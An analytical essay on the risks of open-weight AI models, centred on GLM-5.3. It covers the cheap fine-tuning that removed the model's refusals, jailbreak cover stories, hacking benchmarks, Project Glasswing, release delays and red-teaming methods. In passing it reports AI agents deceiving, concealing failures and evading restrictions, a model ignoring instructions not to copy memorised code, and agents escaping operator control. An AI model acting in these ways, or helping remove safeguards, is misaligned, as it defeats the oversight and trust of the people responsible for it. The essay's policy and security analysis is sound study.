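- Removing the refusals from the weights worked every time.

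Anthropic spent about 2,200 GPU-hours, or roughly $4,400, removing the model's refusals, and estimates that a practised team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests on three benchmarks, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that several developers had published modified versions within days of the model's launch, so most attackers would not have to pay to remove the refusals themselves.

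Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The comparison is fair for the cover story, although the espionage group GTG-1002 fooled an earlier version of Claude with much the same story in 2025. The other two methods failed because Anthropic controls Claude's weights and interface, so their failure doesn't show that Claude's training is more robust.

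GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and needs data-centre hardware, so not everyone who can afford the $1,200 can run the result at home. Vonk, who usually recommends running models locally, describes the remaining barrier as "a rental bill".

### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Anthropic sells closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk points out that Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, a request that "can be genuine concern and convenient at the same time".

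CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. It has no product to sell, but as an American government body it may not be neutral about Chinese technology. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but found American frontier models well ahead. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%. On ExploitGym, the set of tasks OpenAI was using when its agents broke into Hugging Face, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best American model scored 44.4%.

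CAISI's 61.1% and Anthropic's 50 successes out of 410, about 12%, come from the same benchmark. Vonk explains that CAISI takes a model's best result from three attempts and gives credit for partial success, while Anthropic counts every attempt and gives credit only for complete attacks. Their conclusions also differ because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model Anthropic had announced in April, while CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the American frontier as a whole. An open model can match the best closed model of April and still be well behind the frontier in September. According to Kumari, Anthropic said its findings broadly matched CAISI's.

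CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so its scores measure what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Some of these models were available only to vetted users. The American lead on ExploitGym is of little use to an attacker who cannot get through the vetting or past the safeguards.

Z.ai's claims mostly support Anthropic's findings on ability. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that the company advertised GLM-5.3 as slightly better than Mythos 5 at identifying known flaws, scoring 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8%. Z.ai said its model was worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench to Mythos 5's 78.0%. Nobody had independently checked these figures at the time, and a company launching a product has an incentive to make it look capable.

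The two companies disagree about whether access should be wide. Z.ai argues that open-source maintainers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed providers should not control them. It planned to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help defenders, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do.

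Anthropic describes the release as lacking "meaningful safeguards", while Z.ai says it added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights, and Anthropic removed it.

OpenAI had signed the July letter in favour of open weights, but its president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch on 17 August by warning about open models with hacking skills close to the best available. Anthropic was therefore not the only company with doubts about GLM-5.3, although OpenAI, like Anthropic, earns most of its money from closed models.

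Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 complex, multi-stage attacks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. It refused none of the offensive tasks. In a similar but not identical test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten attacks.

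Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that, in a test of finding flaws in open-source code, the model reconstructed some of the code from memory in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model may have memorized some of the flaws instead of discovering them, so its benchmark score might overstate how well it would do on a company's private software. Attackers could still use memorized flaws, because companies rely on open-source code and often install patches late. The model also found previously unknown browser flaws in Anthropic's test, which is evidence that it can do more than reproduce what it memorized.

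### Testing the published model and the worst version of it

Earlier that summer, the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 as Z.ai had published it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology capabilities. It refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

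SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A criminal may get more help from a slightly weaker model that always complies than from a stronger closed model that usually refuses. The closed model therefore counts in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can use it.

NIST's CAISI assessed GLM-5.2's safeguards slightly more favorably. It said the model seemed potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open models, although anyone who hosts it can bypass its safeguards. This need not contradict SaferAI, because a model can resist one set of jailbreak prompts and still comply with an undisguised security task. UK AISI also found that safeguards barely interfered with its tests of open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

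Testing the published version of an open model cannot reveal everything attackers could do with it, because they can retrain it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how much harm the model could do in the worst case, including after hostile fine-tuning. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological threats. The open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

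Zhang summarises OpenAI's study as concluding that the release could add new biological capabilities. The addition on this test was probably small, since other open models already had similar scores. However, the assessment depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, gpt-oss looks almost harmless, but the three together look much more serious when compared with a world that had no open models near expert level.

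A novice using a model that scores close to an expert may still be unable to do an expert's work, because answering questions about a failed experiment is easier than repairing one. Still, OpenAI's approach suits open releases better than SaferAI's, because it tries to measure what a capable attacker would end up with. SaferAI's test is a better guide to what happens when someone downloads the model and simply asks it for help. Ideally, developers would run both tests and have someone else check the results.

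Neither kind of test can prove that a release is safe, because a tester may miss a method that an attacker later finds. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

All of these results describe what models can do in tests, not how many victims there have been. UK AISI's simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. Anthropic's and Irregular's tests also took place in controlled environments. An attack that works in such tests may fail against a well-defended company but succeed against a badly defended one.

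There is little public evidence of cyberattacks that use open models. One example is LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described in July 2025. It used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands, which it then ran on the victim's computer. CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The model played a minor role, since an ordinary programmer could have written the commands in advance. The malware also accessed the model through a hosted service at Hugging Face, so the attackers did not have the privacy of running the model themselves.

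The best-documented cyberattacks carried out mostly by AI involved closed models. GTG-1002 used Claude, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. This is some evidence that serious attackers did not need open models, at least until recently. The record so far doesn't support the claim that open weights have caused great damage through cyberattacks, but it is well established that offenders use open image models to make child abuse material.

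However, the small number of known attacks is weak evidence that the risk is low. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 by monitoring its own customers. If the group had run an open model privately, probably nobody would have learned which model it used for the break-ins. GLM-5.3 has also been available too briefly for investigators to have found and published many cases.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe expects open models to help criminals with many kinds of work. He describes a criminal economy of brokers, payment services and weapons markets, most of which does not depend on any single difficult task. A privately run AI agent could help with many tasks at once. A criminal might supervise a team of agents as they break into a network and spread through it, with no provider watching. If Saxe is right, tests that measure only how well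 a model writes attack code miss part of the marginal risk. But this is a projection, and his existing examples come from attacks that used Claude, a closed model.

Defenders can use the same models, as Hugging Face did. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web. Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different organisations. Hugging Face had a capable model running within hours, but few hospitals have staff who could do that.

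An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that it is impossible to keep dangerous models away from bad actors and that governments should concentrate on securing their own and private systems. That work would be useful with or without open models. But even if attackers will eventually gain an ability, delaying them by a few months reduces the harm in the meantime, as in the example of the developer whose rival is about to publish.

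An Astral Codex Ten essay defends waiting for evidence of harm before restricting open weights. It predicts that AI will double the effect of a biological attack before multiplying it a thousandfold, so a small attack would alarm governments in time. It notes that the median death toll in a list of past bioterrorism incidents not carried out by governments is zero. The essay acknowledges that such attacks are rare and AI progress is fast, so there may be no small warning attack. A ban after the first attack also would not recall models that were already public. Waiting is easier to defend for hacking, where attacks are frequent and most damage is repairable, than for a contagious disease.

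### Whether the lag limits the danger of losing control

Some people worry less about misuse, which requires a person who wants to do harm, than about losing control of AI, meaning that AI systems pursue their own aims and nobody can stop them. Open weights might seem especially dangerous here, because no company can shut down every copy of a misbehaving model.

Astral Codex Ten argues that open weights add only a limited danger here:

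- The best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years and will probably stay ahead.
- If closed developers learn to align their models, so that the models reliably do what people intend, the aligned models will be about six months ahead too.
- During those months they can warn people about dangerous open models and help prepare defences.
- Once the dangerous open models arrive, the defenders will still have the stronger AI.

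The essay says that nobody currently knows how to align AI, and it doesn't assume that anyone will succeed. If closed developers fail, their own models will probably become uncontrollable first, and a ban on open weights would not prevent that. The essay also notes that people who download a model today can use it but can't improve it to the level of the frontier, because that takes enormous computing power. In 2016 its author opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open, partly because he expected anyone with a leaked system to be able to compete with its inventors.

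Events so far fit the idea that the most serious problems appear first in frontier models. The Straits Times cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. Irregular saw GLM-5.3 repeatedly copy code from memory after the testers told it not to. But there was no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had escaped their operators' control, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

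Defenders may have less time than the essay assumes. UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, and CAISI estimates about four. Hacking matters here because an uncontrolled AI might use it to escape or copy itself. Closed models could also lose their lead immediately if someone stole their weights.

Closed developers' lead over open developers also shrinks if they slow down to be careful. Suppose closed developers stopped training stronger models for four months to solve an alignment problem, while open developers carried on. By the end of the pause, the open models would have roughly caught up. To keep their lead, the closed developers would have to continue building more powerful systems during the months they had meant to spend making them safe.

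Some defences also take longer than six months. Amodei expects vaccines and other protections against a new pandemic virus to take years, and Astral Codex Ten itself says that alignment research could take years. A stronger AI might speed up this work, but the work would still have to wait for factories, clinical trials and people willing to install software updates.

The argument is least convincing if alignment partly succeeds. If a company's model usually obeys but occasionally tries to escape, the company might keep it under control by monitoring it and shutting it down when necessary. An open model with the same flaw would run on thousands of machines whose owners may not monitor it, and some owners might remove the training that makes it obedient. The open release would then add danger of its own, and a lead of a few months would help only if defenders used it to prepare for copies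 that nobody can recall.

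## Head starts for defenders and other conditions on release

A lead of a few months helps defenders only if they can finish their repairs in that time. The signatories of the July letter instead want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers', and they expect wide access to make everyone safer. Their claim is less convincing because defenders have more work left than attackers after using the model.

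### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

An attacker who finds a flaw in a program has to write code that exploits it. A defender who finds the same flaw has a longer list of jobs:

1. Check that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is.
2. Report it privately to whoever maintains the program.
3. Wait while the maintainer writes and tests a patch, a corrected version of the faulty code.
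4. Get everyone who runs the program to install the patch.

AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than it has sped up these jobs. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gives two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw found by the company's model. Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

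Suppose attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day and find the same flaw at the same moment. Users are then exposed for this long:

exposure = checking and reporting + patching + installation − writing the attack

If checking and reporting a flaw takes a week, patching it takes two weeks, installing the patch takes 30 days, and the attacker needs one day, the exposure is 50 days. Only the two weeks for patching is a real figure. The time spent finding the flaw doesn't affect the exposure because it is the same for both sides. A model that finds flaws ten times faster would therefore leave the exposure at 50 days, but more flaws might be open at once. A 50-day head start for defenders would remove the exposure if they had enough people to deal with every flaw.

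Attackers get another opportunity when the patch comes out, because comparing the old code with the new can show where the flaw was. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3-Flash started its $20 attack from public information, and one of the flaws it used had only recently become known. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that the time between a patch and the first attack has collapsed. By convention, people who find a flaw wait about 45 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. The wait protects users less if attackers can work out the details from the patch.

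Administrators sometimes have good reason to delay installing a patch. Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) describes an April Microsoft update that could make some company servers restart repeatedly. Testing it on a spare machine first would have avoided the problem but left the servers exposed for longer. The same article reports that NIST, which runs the American government's database of software flaws, added technical details to more than 42,000 entries in 2025 and cannot keep up with the number of new ones. NIST will prioritize flaws that attackers already use and those in government or critical software.

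Defenders can search a program for flaws before releasing it, an advantage that attackers can't match. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic expects such models to make software much safer eventually, but sees new risks in the meantime, while people find flaws faster than they patch them.

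Zhang is less optimistic, because defenders have to cover every way in, whereas an attacker needs to succeed only once. Current AI tools are also too unreliable for defenders to trust fully in the systems attackers most want to reach. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly thought attackers might have the advantage, at least in the short term.

Equal access probably favours defenders in software that its maker tests thoroughly and updates automatically, such as a browser. It probably favours attackers in software that nobody maintains or that users rarely update, such as the firmware in an old router.

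### Why the answer is different for biology

A vaccine is the nearest equivalent in biology to a patch. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei's example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. People received the first doses within a year of its launch, but vaccinating most of the world took much longer. Giving vaccine researchers the same model as the attacker might speed up vaccine design, but it would do less for clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery, which take much of the time.

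Some other defences, however, can be ready before an attack. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier that checks its orders can refuse a dangerous one whichever model the customer used, and it doesn't need an equally good model of its own. This is close to Pliny's advice to put safety work into the physical world.

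Amodei worries that an attacker could manage with widely available materials, in which case there might be no supplier able to refuse. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether making such a weapon still requires something hard to get. He wants testing to answer questions like this. Tests can measure how much a model helps with each step, but regulators would also need to know what people can buy without being checked.

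The consequences of a slow defense also differ between cybersecurity and biosecurity. A company can often restore its files from a backup, but a contagious disease keeps spreading while defenders work. In both fields, attackers and defenders with identical models could still be far from evenly matched.

Data filtering is the most promising safeguard for developers of open models, and it seems better suited to biology, where defenders are slowest, than to hacking. Giving defenders a head start matters more in hacking.

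### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave software defenders a head start in April 2026 by keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public and offering it to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The organisations included Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Nvidia, Broadcom and the Linux Foundation, according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. Anthropic promised $100 million in credits for running the model.

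In May, Anthropic loosened the confidentiality rules in its agreements with partners so that they could share their findings with other companies, governments and the public. It began admitting more organisations in June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts the expansion at about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

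After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic's May report gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

Anthropic gave more detail about a separate project, in which it used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source programs. The table shows its progress on flaws of high or critical severity as of 22 May.

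| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Checked so far, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (including some unchecked ones that maintainers had asked for) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The flaws the model identified were usually real, but it often overrated their severity. Most of the delay came afterwards, while people checked, reported and repaired the flaws. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 6%.

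Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic had said it was holding back details because publishing them before users installed patches would help attackers. It had attributed the low number partly to overloaded maintainers, patches released without public notice, and how recent most of the reports were.

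By November the reports were no longer recent, but few of the flaws had been fixed. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes after seven months of Glasswing, despite thousands of reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). His total is lower than the 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single version of Firefox, so it must omit some fixes made with the model's help. Even if the true number is several times higher, most of the flaws the model found in open-source software are probably still unpatched.

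Companies can patch flaws faster when they own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster because a company's staff can change its own code at once, while fixing an open-source flaw usually means waiting for a volunteer.

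The head start lasted less than five months. When Glasswing began, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, spoke of preparing for such abilities to become widely available "in 6, 12, 24 months". Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, and Fasano and colleagues treat it as the kind of model Glasswing was meant to prepare for. Anyone could then use a comparable model to search for flaws that were still unpatched.

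The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in its first six weeks. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against the most alarming predictions, although six weeks is a short time.

The head start was never complete. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. The security company Aisle claimed that its own system did better in several tests, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

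Glasswing seems to have helped most where the organisation that found a flaw could also fix it. Volunteer projects mainly got a longer queue of reports. More staff to write patches might have helped them more than extra months. Anthropic has since partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project that will help maintainers process the reports.

### Delaying the weights

Z.ai used a similar approach with an open model. According to Axios, it gave selected security partners controlled access to GLM-5.3 during a planned two-week delay before publishing the weights. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected late in training.

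The reporters Baptista and Chen compared the arrangement to Glasswing. They quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, who said that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying open weights. Concordia later wrote safety guidelines with Z.ai, so Wagner is close to the industry he was describing.

Delaying a release gives the developer time to find out whether the model is more harmful than it thought, while it can still cancel the release. It also gives defenders time to repair software that the model would help people attack.

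The delay was too short for the second purpose. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the weights appeared on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement and three days ahead of schedule. Eleven days is less than the average time needed to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos, and leaves no time to install the patch. Z.ai also spent part of the delay strengthening safeguards, but attackers can cheaply remove safeguards built into the weights.

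A delay would do more good if it ended when the partners had patched the worst vulnerabilities they found, rather than on a date fixed in advance. A company that has announced a date may release a model it should have withheld, because it doesn't want to break its promise. But competition makes it hard to wait for the patches. A developer that waits four months may see a rival publish a similar model after two, and the last two months of waiting will then lose it customers without protecting anyone.

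### Licence conditions

GLM-5.3's licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition. If a business gives others access to the model as a service, and it and its affiliates have taken in more than $10 billion over any twelve months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that build the model into their own products are exempt, as noze explains.

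The condition could reduce misuse through large hosting companies, since Z.ai could ask them to filter requests and watch for abuse. However, it covers the companies most likely to have such protections already and exempts small hosts, which may have none. It also gives Z.ai some power over its largest potential competitors in selling access to GLM-5.3, which may be partly why Z.ai wanted it.

No licence will stop a criminal gang that runs the model on rented machines. The gang also has an easier option, because GLM-5.3-Flash comes under the ordinary MIT licence. Flash has 321 billion weights, compared with about 753 billion for GLM-5.3. (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gave 320 billion for GLM-5.3, but that is the size of Flash.) By 2 September people had downloaded Flash more than 440,000 times and GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times.

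Licence restrictions on an original model also do not reliably carry over to the modified versions that people upload, according to research cited in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A licence is most useful against companies with lawyers and assets. It can influence how they deploy a model, but most of the attackers discussed so far would ignore it.

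### Capability thresholds

A threshold is a limit on a model's dangerous abilities. The developer sets it in advance and states what it will do if a model passes it. Most large AI companies have policies that set thresholds, but they wrote many of them for models they would keep on their own servers. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, adapts thresholds to open-weight models.

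Tse and colleagues consider four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three create more risk than society can absorb. They argue that the threshold should be lower for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can monitor its users after release. They also want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after retraining, rather than by how it behaves as released.

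The result puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even from versions without safeguards | Publishes the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures | Releases in stages, limits access to approved people, or offers the model through an API while it decides |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for an unacceptable harm | Suspends or postpones the release |

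Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. By their own definition, the model would be hard to place in the green zone, given what it can do without its refusals. The yellow zone allows staged release, but the last stage for GLM-5.3 was full publication after eleven days, and the earlier stages left little lasting protection. Tse and colleagues accept that a developer who later decides a published model belongs in the red zone can no longer withdraw it, and that others will have to limit the damage.

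The framework has no formula for combining the four factors, so two careful developers could disagree about the same model, and each has a commercial reason to choose the more convenient answer. Resilience also varies between countries. A model that a well-defended country could handle safely might cause serious trouble in a poorly defended one, and published weights are available in both. A developer who takes resilience seriously would have to consider the least resilient places the model could reach, which might rule out many releases.

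(The framework covers misuse and accidents and leaves out loss of control. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, which fits the pattern of incidents so far.)

One yellow-zone option is to release the weights only to approved people, and Özcan and colleagues suggest something similar for the most advanced models. This approach preserves much of the benefit for researchers but depends on every recipient keeping the weights private. Meta tried it in 2023 with its first LLaMA model, and someone put the weights online within about a week.

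A threshold must also specify a particular attacker. Zhang compares describing the attacker in advance to medical researchers registering their analysis plan before they see a trial's results. A developer who waited until after the tests could choose the kind of attacker for whom the results look harmless.

For open weights, Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. Ordinary users can download a model whose safeguards a professional team has already removed, so a test of novices should give them that version rather than the original.

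Even a careful test may be inconclusive. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can manage that uncertainty by adding safeguards and monitoring how people use the model. The developer of an open model has to decide before publication, and if it treated every inconclusive result as a failure, it might soon be unable to publish any frontier model.

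### Testing open and closed models alike

Companies currently make most of these decisions alone. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra tests, but according to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation. DeepSeek and Alibaba may have had good reasons to think their models were safe, but outsiders could not check those reasons.

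Amodei proposes mandatory tests of open and closed models for hacking, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Mandatory testing addresses the danger that a developer publishes a harmful model through ignorance, haste or commercial pressure.

Open and closed models can be held to equal rules without taking identical tests. A closed model runs with its filters in place, so it makes sense to test it both with and without them. A fair test of an open model has to include retrained versions. An open model could then fail at a level of ability where a closed one passes. This difference reflects what attackers can obtain, though supporters of openness may call it discrimination.

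Testing can fail because the tests miss something, or because the developer is outside the tester's reach. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the weights became available for download. A late assessment can still warn defenders, but it cannot prevent people from obtaining the model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

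A testing rule could also favour large companies if the tests are expensive, which is why the exemption for smaller developers matters. But a model's ability does not depend only on the size of its developer. Z.ai used the same base model for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and got all the improvement from further training. Regulators would miss this kind of progress if they exempted a model at release and never looked at the models later built from it. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data, the training methods, the tools or the form of release change materially.

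### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act relaxes some duties for open models, but not for the most powerful ones. A company that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires of closed developers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must evaluate them, test them against attack, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

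Tse and colleagues explain that under the European rules, someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or its systemic risk becomes its legal provider, with a provider's duties. This closes a loophole for companies that adapt open models, but is unlikely to deter someone who anonymously uploads a version with its refusals removed.

In the United States, politicians and companies have argued mainly about whether to restrict open models, especially Chinese ones. In July, Lawfare repeated a claim from an unnamed source close to the Trump administration that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every few months. The claim is hard to check, and Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated such a ban. He also wrote in July that the administration had moved towards testing models before release. California already requires frontier developers to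 disclose how they manage risks. Zhang observes that for weapons and hacking, governments have mostly demanded transparency and not prescribed particular safeguards.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban would leave the field to Chinese models, which people around the world would keep downloading. He proposes that the government promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only when they deliver open models that meet set standards of performance and safety.

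The proposal's effect depends on its safety standard. If it required safeguards that survive determined retraining, no frontier model would currently qualify for the money. If it accepted ordinary refusal training, the government would be paying for more models that attackers can alter for a few thousand dollars. A standard based on what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards would avoid both problems, though it might exclude the models that are best at hacking.

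China's government still promotes open models but has begun to show some caution. In a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source and warned about how AI was advancing, according to The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business. The magazine suggests that limits on open models may now be necessary. China's national cybersecurity standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. These recommendations, like Z.ai's delay, are much weaker than a ban.

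Hedlin thinks the United States and China would agree on safety standards more easily if both published frontier open models, because each would then be giving up something similar. An American proposal to restrict a kind of model that only China makes would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor. The point is fair, but the United States could offer something in return without publishing its strongest models, by accepting the same tests for its closed ones, as Amodei proposes.

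## Testing the whole system instead of the model

The tests that Amodei wants governments to require would mainly measure what a model can do. A company that installs an AI assistant also needs to know what can go wrong once the model has a mailbox and permissions and reads text from strangers. BT6's hackers think most security work belongs at this system level. Researchers with no stake in the dispute over open weights have reached similar conclusions and have specific methods for testing a whole system.

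### Scale AI's recommendations

Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that research on red-teaming has concentrated on the wrong problems. They work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. They separate a model, the trained network itself, from a product, an application built on it for some purpose. A system is the product together with its users, its monitoring, the engineers who maintain it and its other surroundings. They make three recommendations:

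- Test a product against its own safety specification before testing it against abstract ethical principles or social biases. A tool for novelists may write violent scenes, but a maths tutor for children should not.
- Use realistic threat models, meaning realistic assumptions about who attacks, what they want and what they can do. Someone attacking a hosted chatbot can hold a long conversation but cannot send unlimited requests, because the provider may ban them. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, so a test of an open model should allow for that.
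- Give the safety of the system priority over the robustness of the model.

One reason for the last recommendation is that whether an action is harmful can depend on where it happens. For example, saving a password in a browser is fine on a personal computer but unwise on a library computer. Defenders also have more options with a system than with a model alone. A provider can judge a long series of actions together, ban users who repeatedly try to cause harm, and block a new attack before many people have copied it. Wang and colleagues want red teams to attack the monitoring too, by trying to finish a harmful task without setting off an alarm.

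Testing against a specification gives a lot of power to whoever writes it. If an addictive product were profitable but bad for vulnerable users, the company would have little reason to forbid that harm in its specification. Wang and colleagues therefore tell testers to look for harms that the specification leaves out. They also accept that research into AI's effects on society needs a common standard of harm, which no single product's rules can supply.

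Attack success rates can be misleading. If a red team tries one jailbreak, succeeds and stops, it reports a success rate of 100%. If it also tries 99 attacks that don't work, it reports 1%, though the model is equally vulnerable in both cases. A rate is useful only if the reader knows which attacks the testers tried, how often they tried them, and what each success would have allowed an attacker to do.

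### Joining AI and cyber red-teaming

Companies have long tested their computer networks by hiring people to break into them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025), written mostly by people at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of this older practice.

One review covered 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. In all of the AI papers, the testers exploited an AI component, but none of the papers reported agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning the system, or exploiting its ordinary software. The cyber papers covered more stages of an attack, but their testers never exploited an AI component. Published papers may not reflect what companies do privately.

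Real attackers use whichever weakness is easiest, whether it is in the model or the software, and a team that examines only one of them can miss a route that passes through both. Sinha and colleagues add that components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, which Scale AI compares to household cleaners that nobody should mix. Good controls can also make a secure system out of insecure parts, so a company whose model sometimes obeys hidden instructions can still build a safe product with it.

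Cyber red teams would bring established practices to a merger with AI red teams, including written rules of engagement, profiles of likely attackers and agreed procedures for disclosing flaws. Sinha and colleagues describe a case where poor disclosure left a flaw in place. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

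AI specialists would bring experience with flaws that nobody knows how to fix fully. A small code change fixes most software bugs, but researchers have made little progress in over a decade of work on images that fool image-recognition models. Cybersecurity has a few problems like this too, such as Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. Spectre has no general fix, so the industry blocks the known attacks and adds other protections around the weak point. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating AI models the same way.

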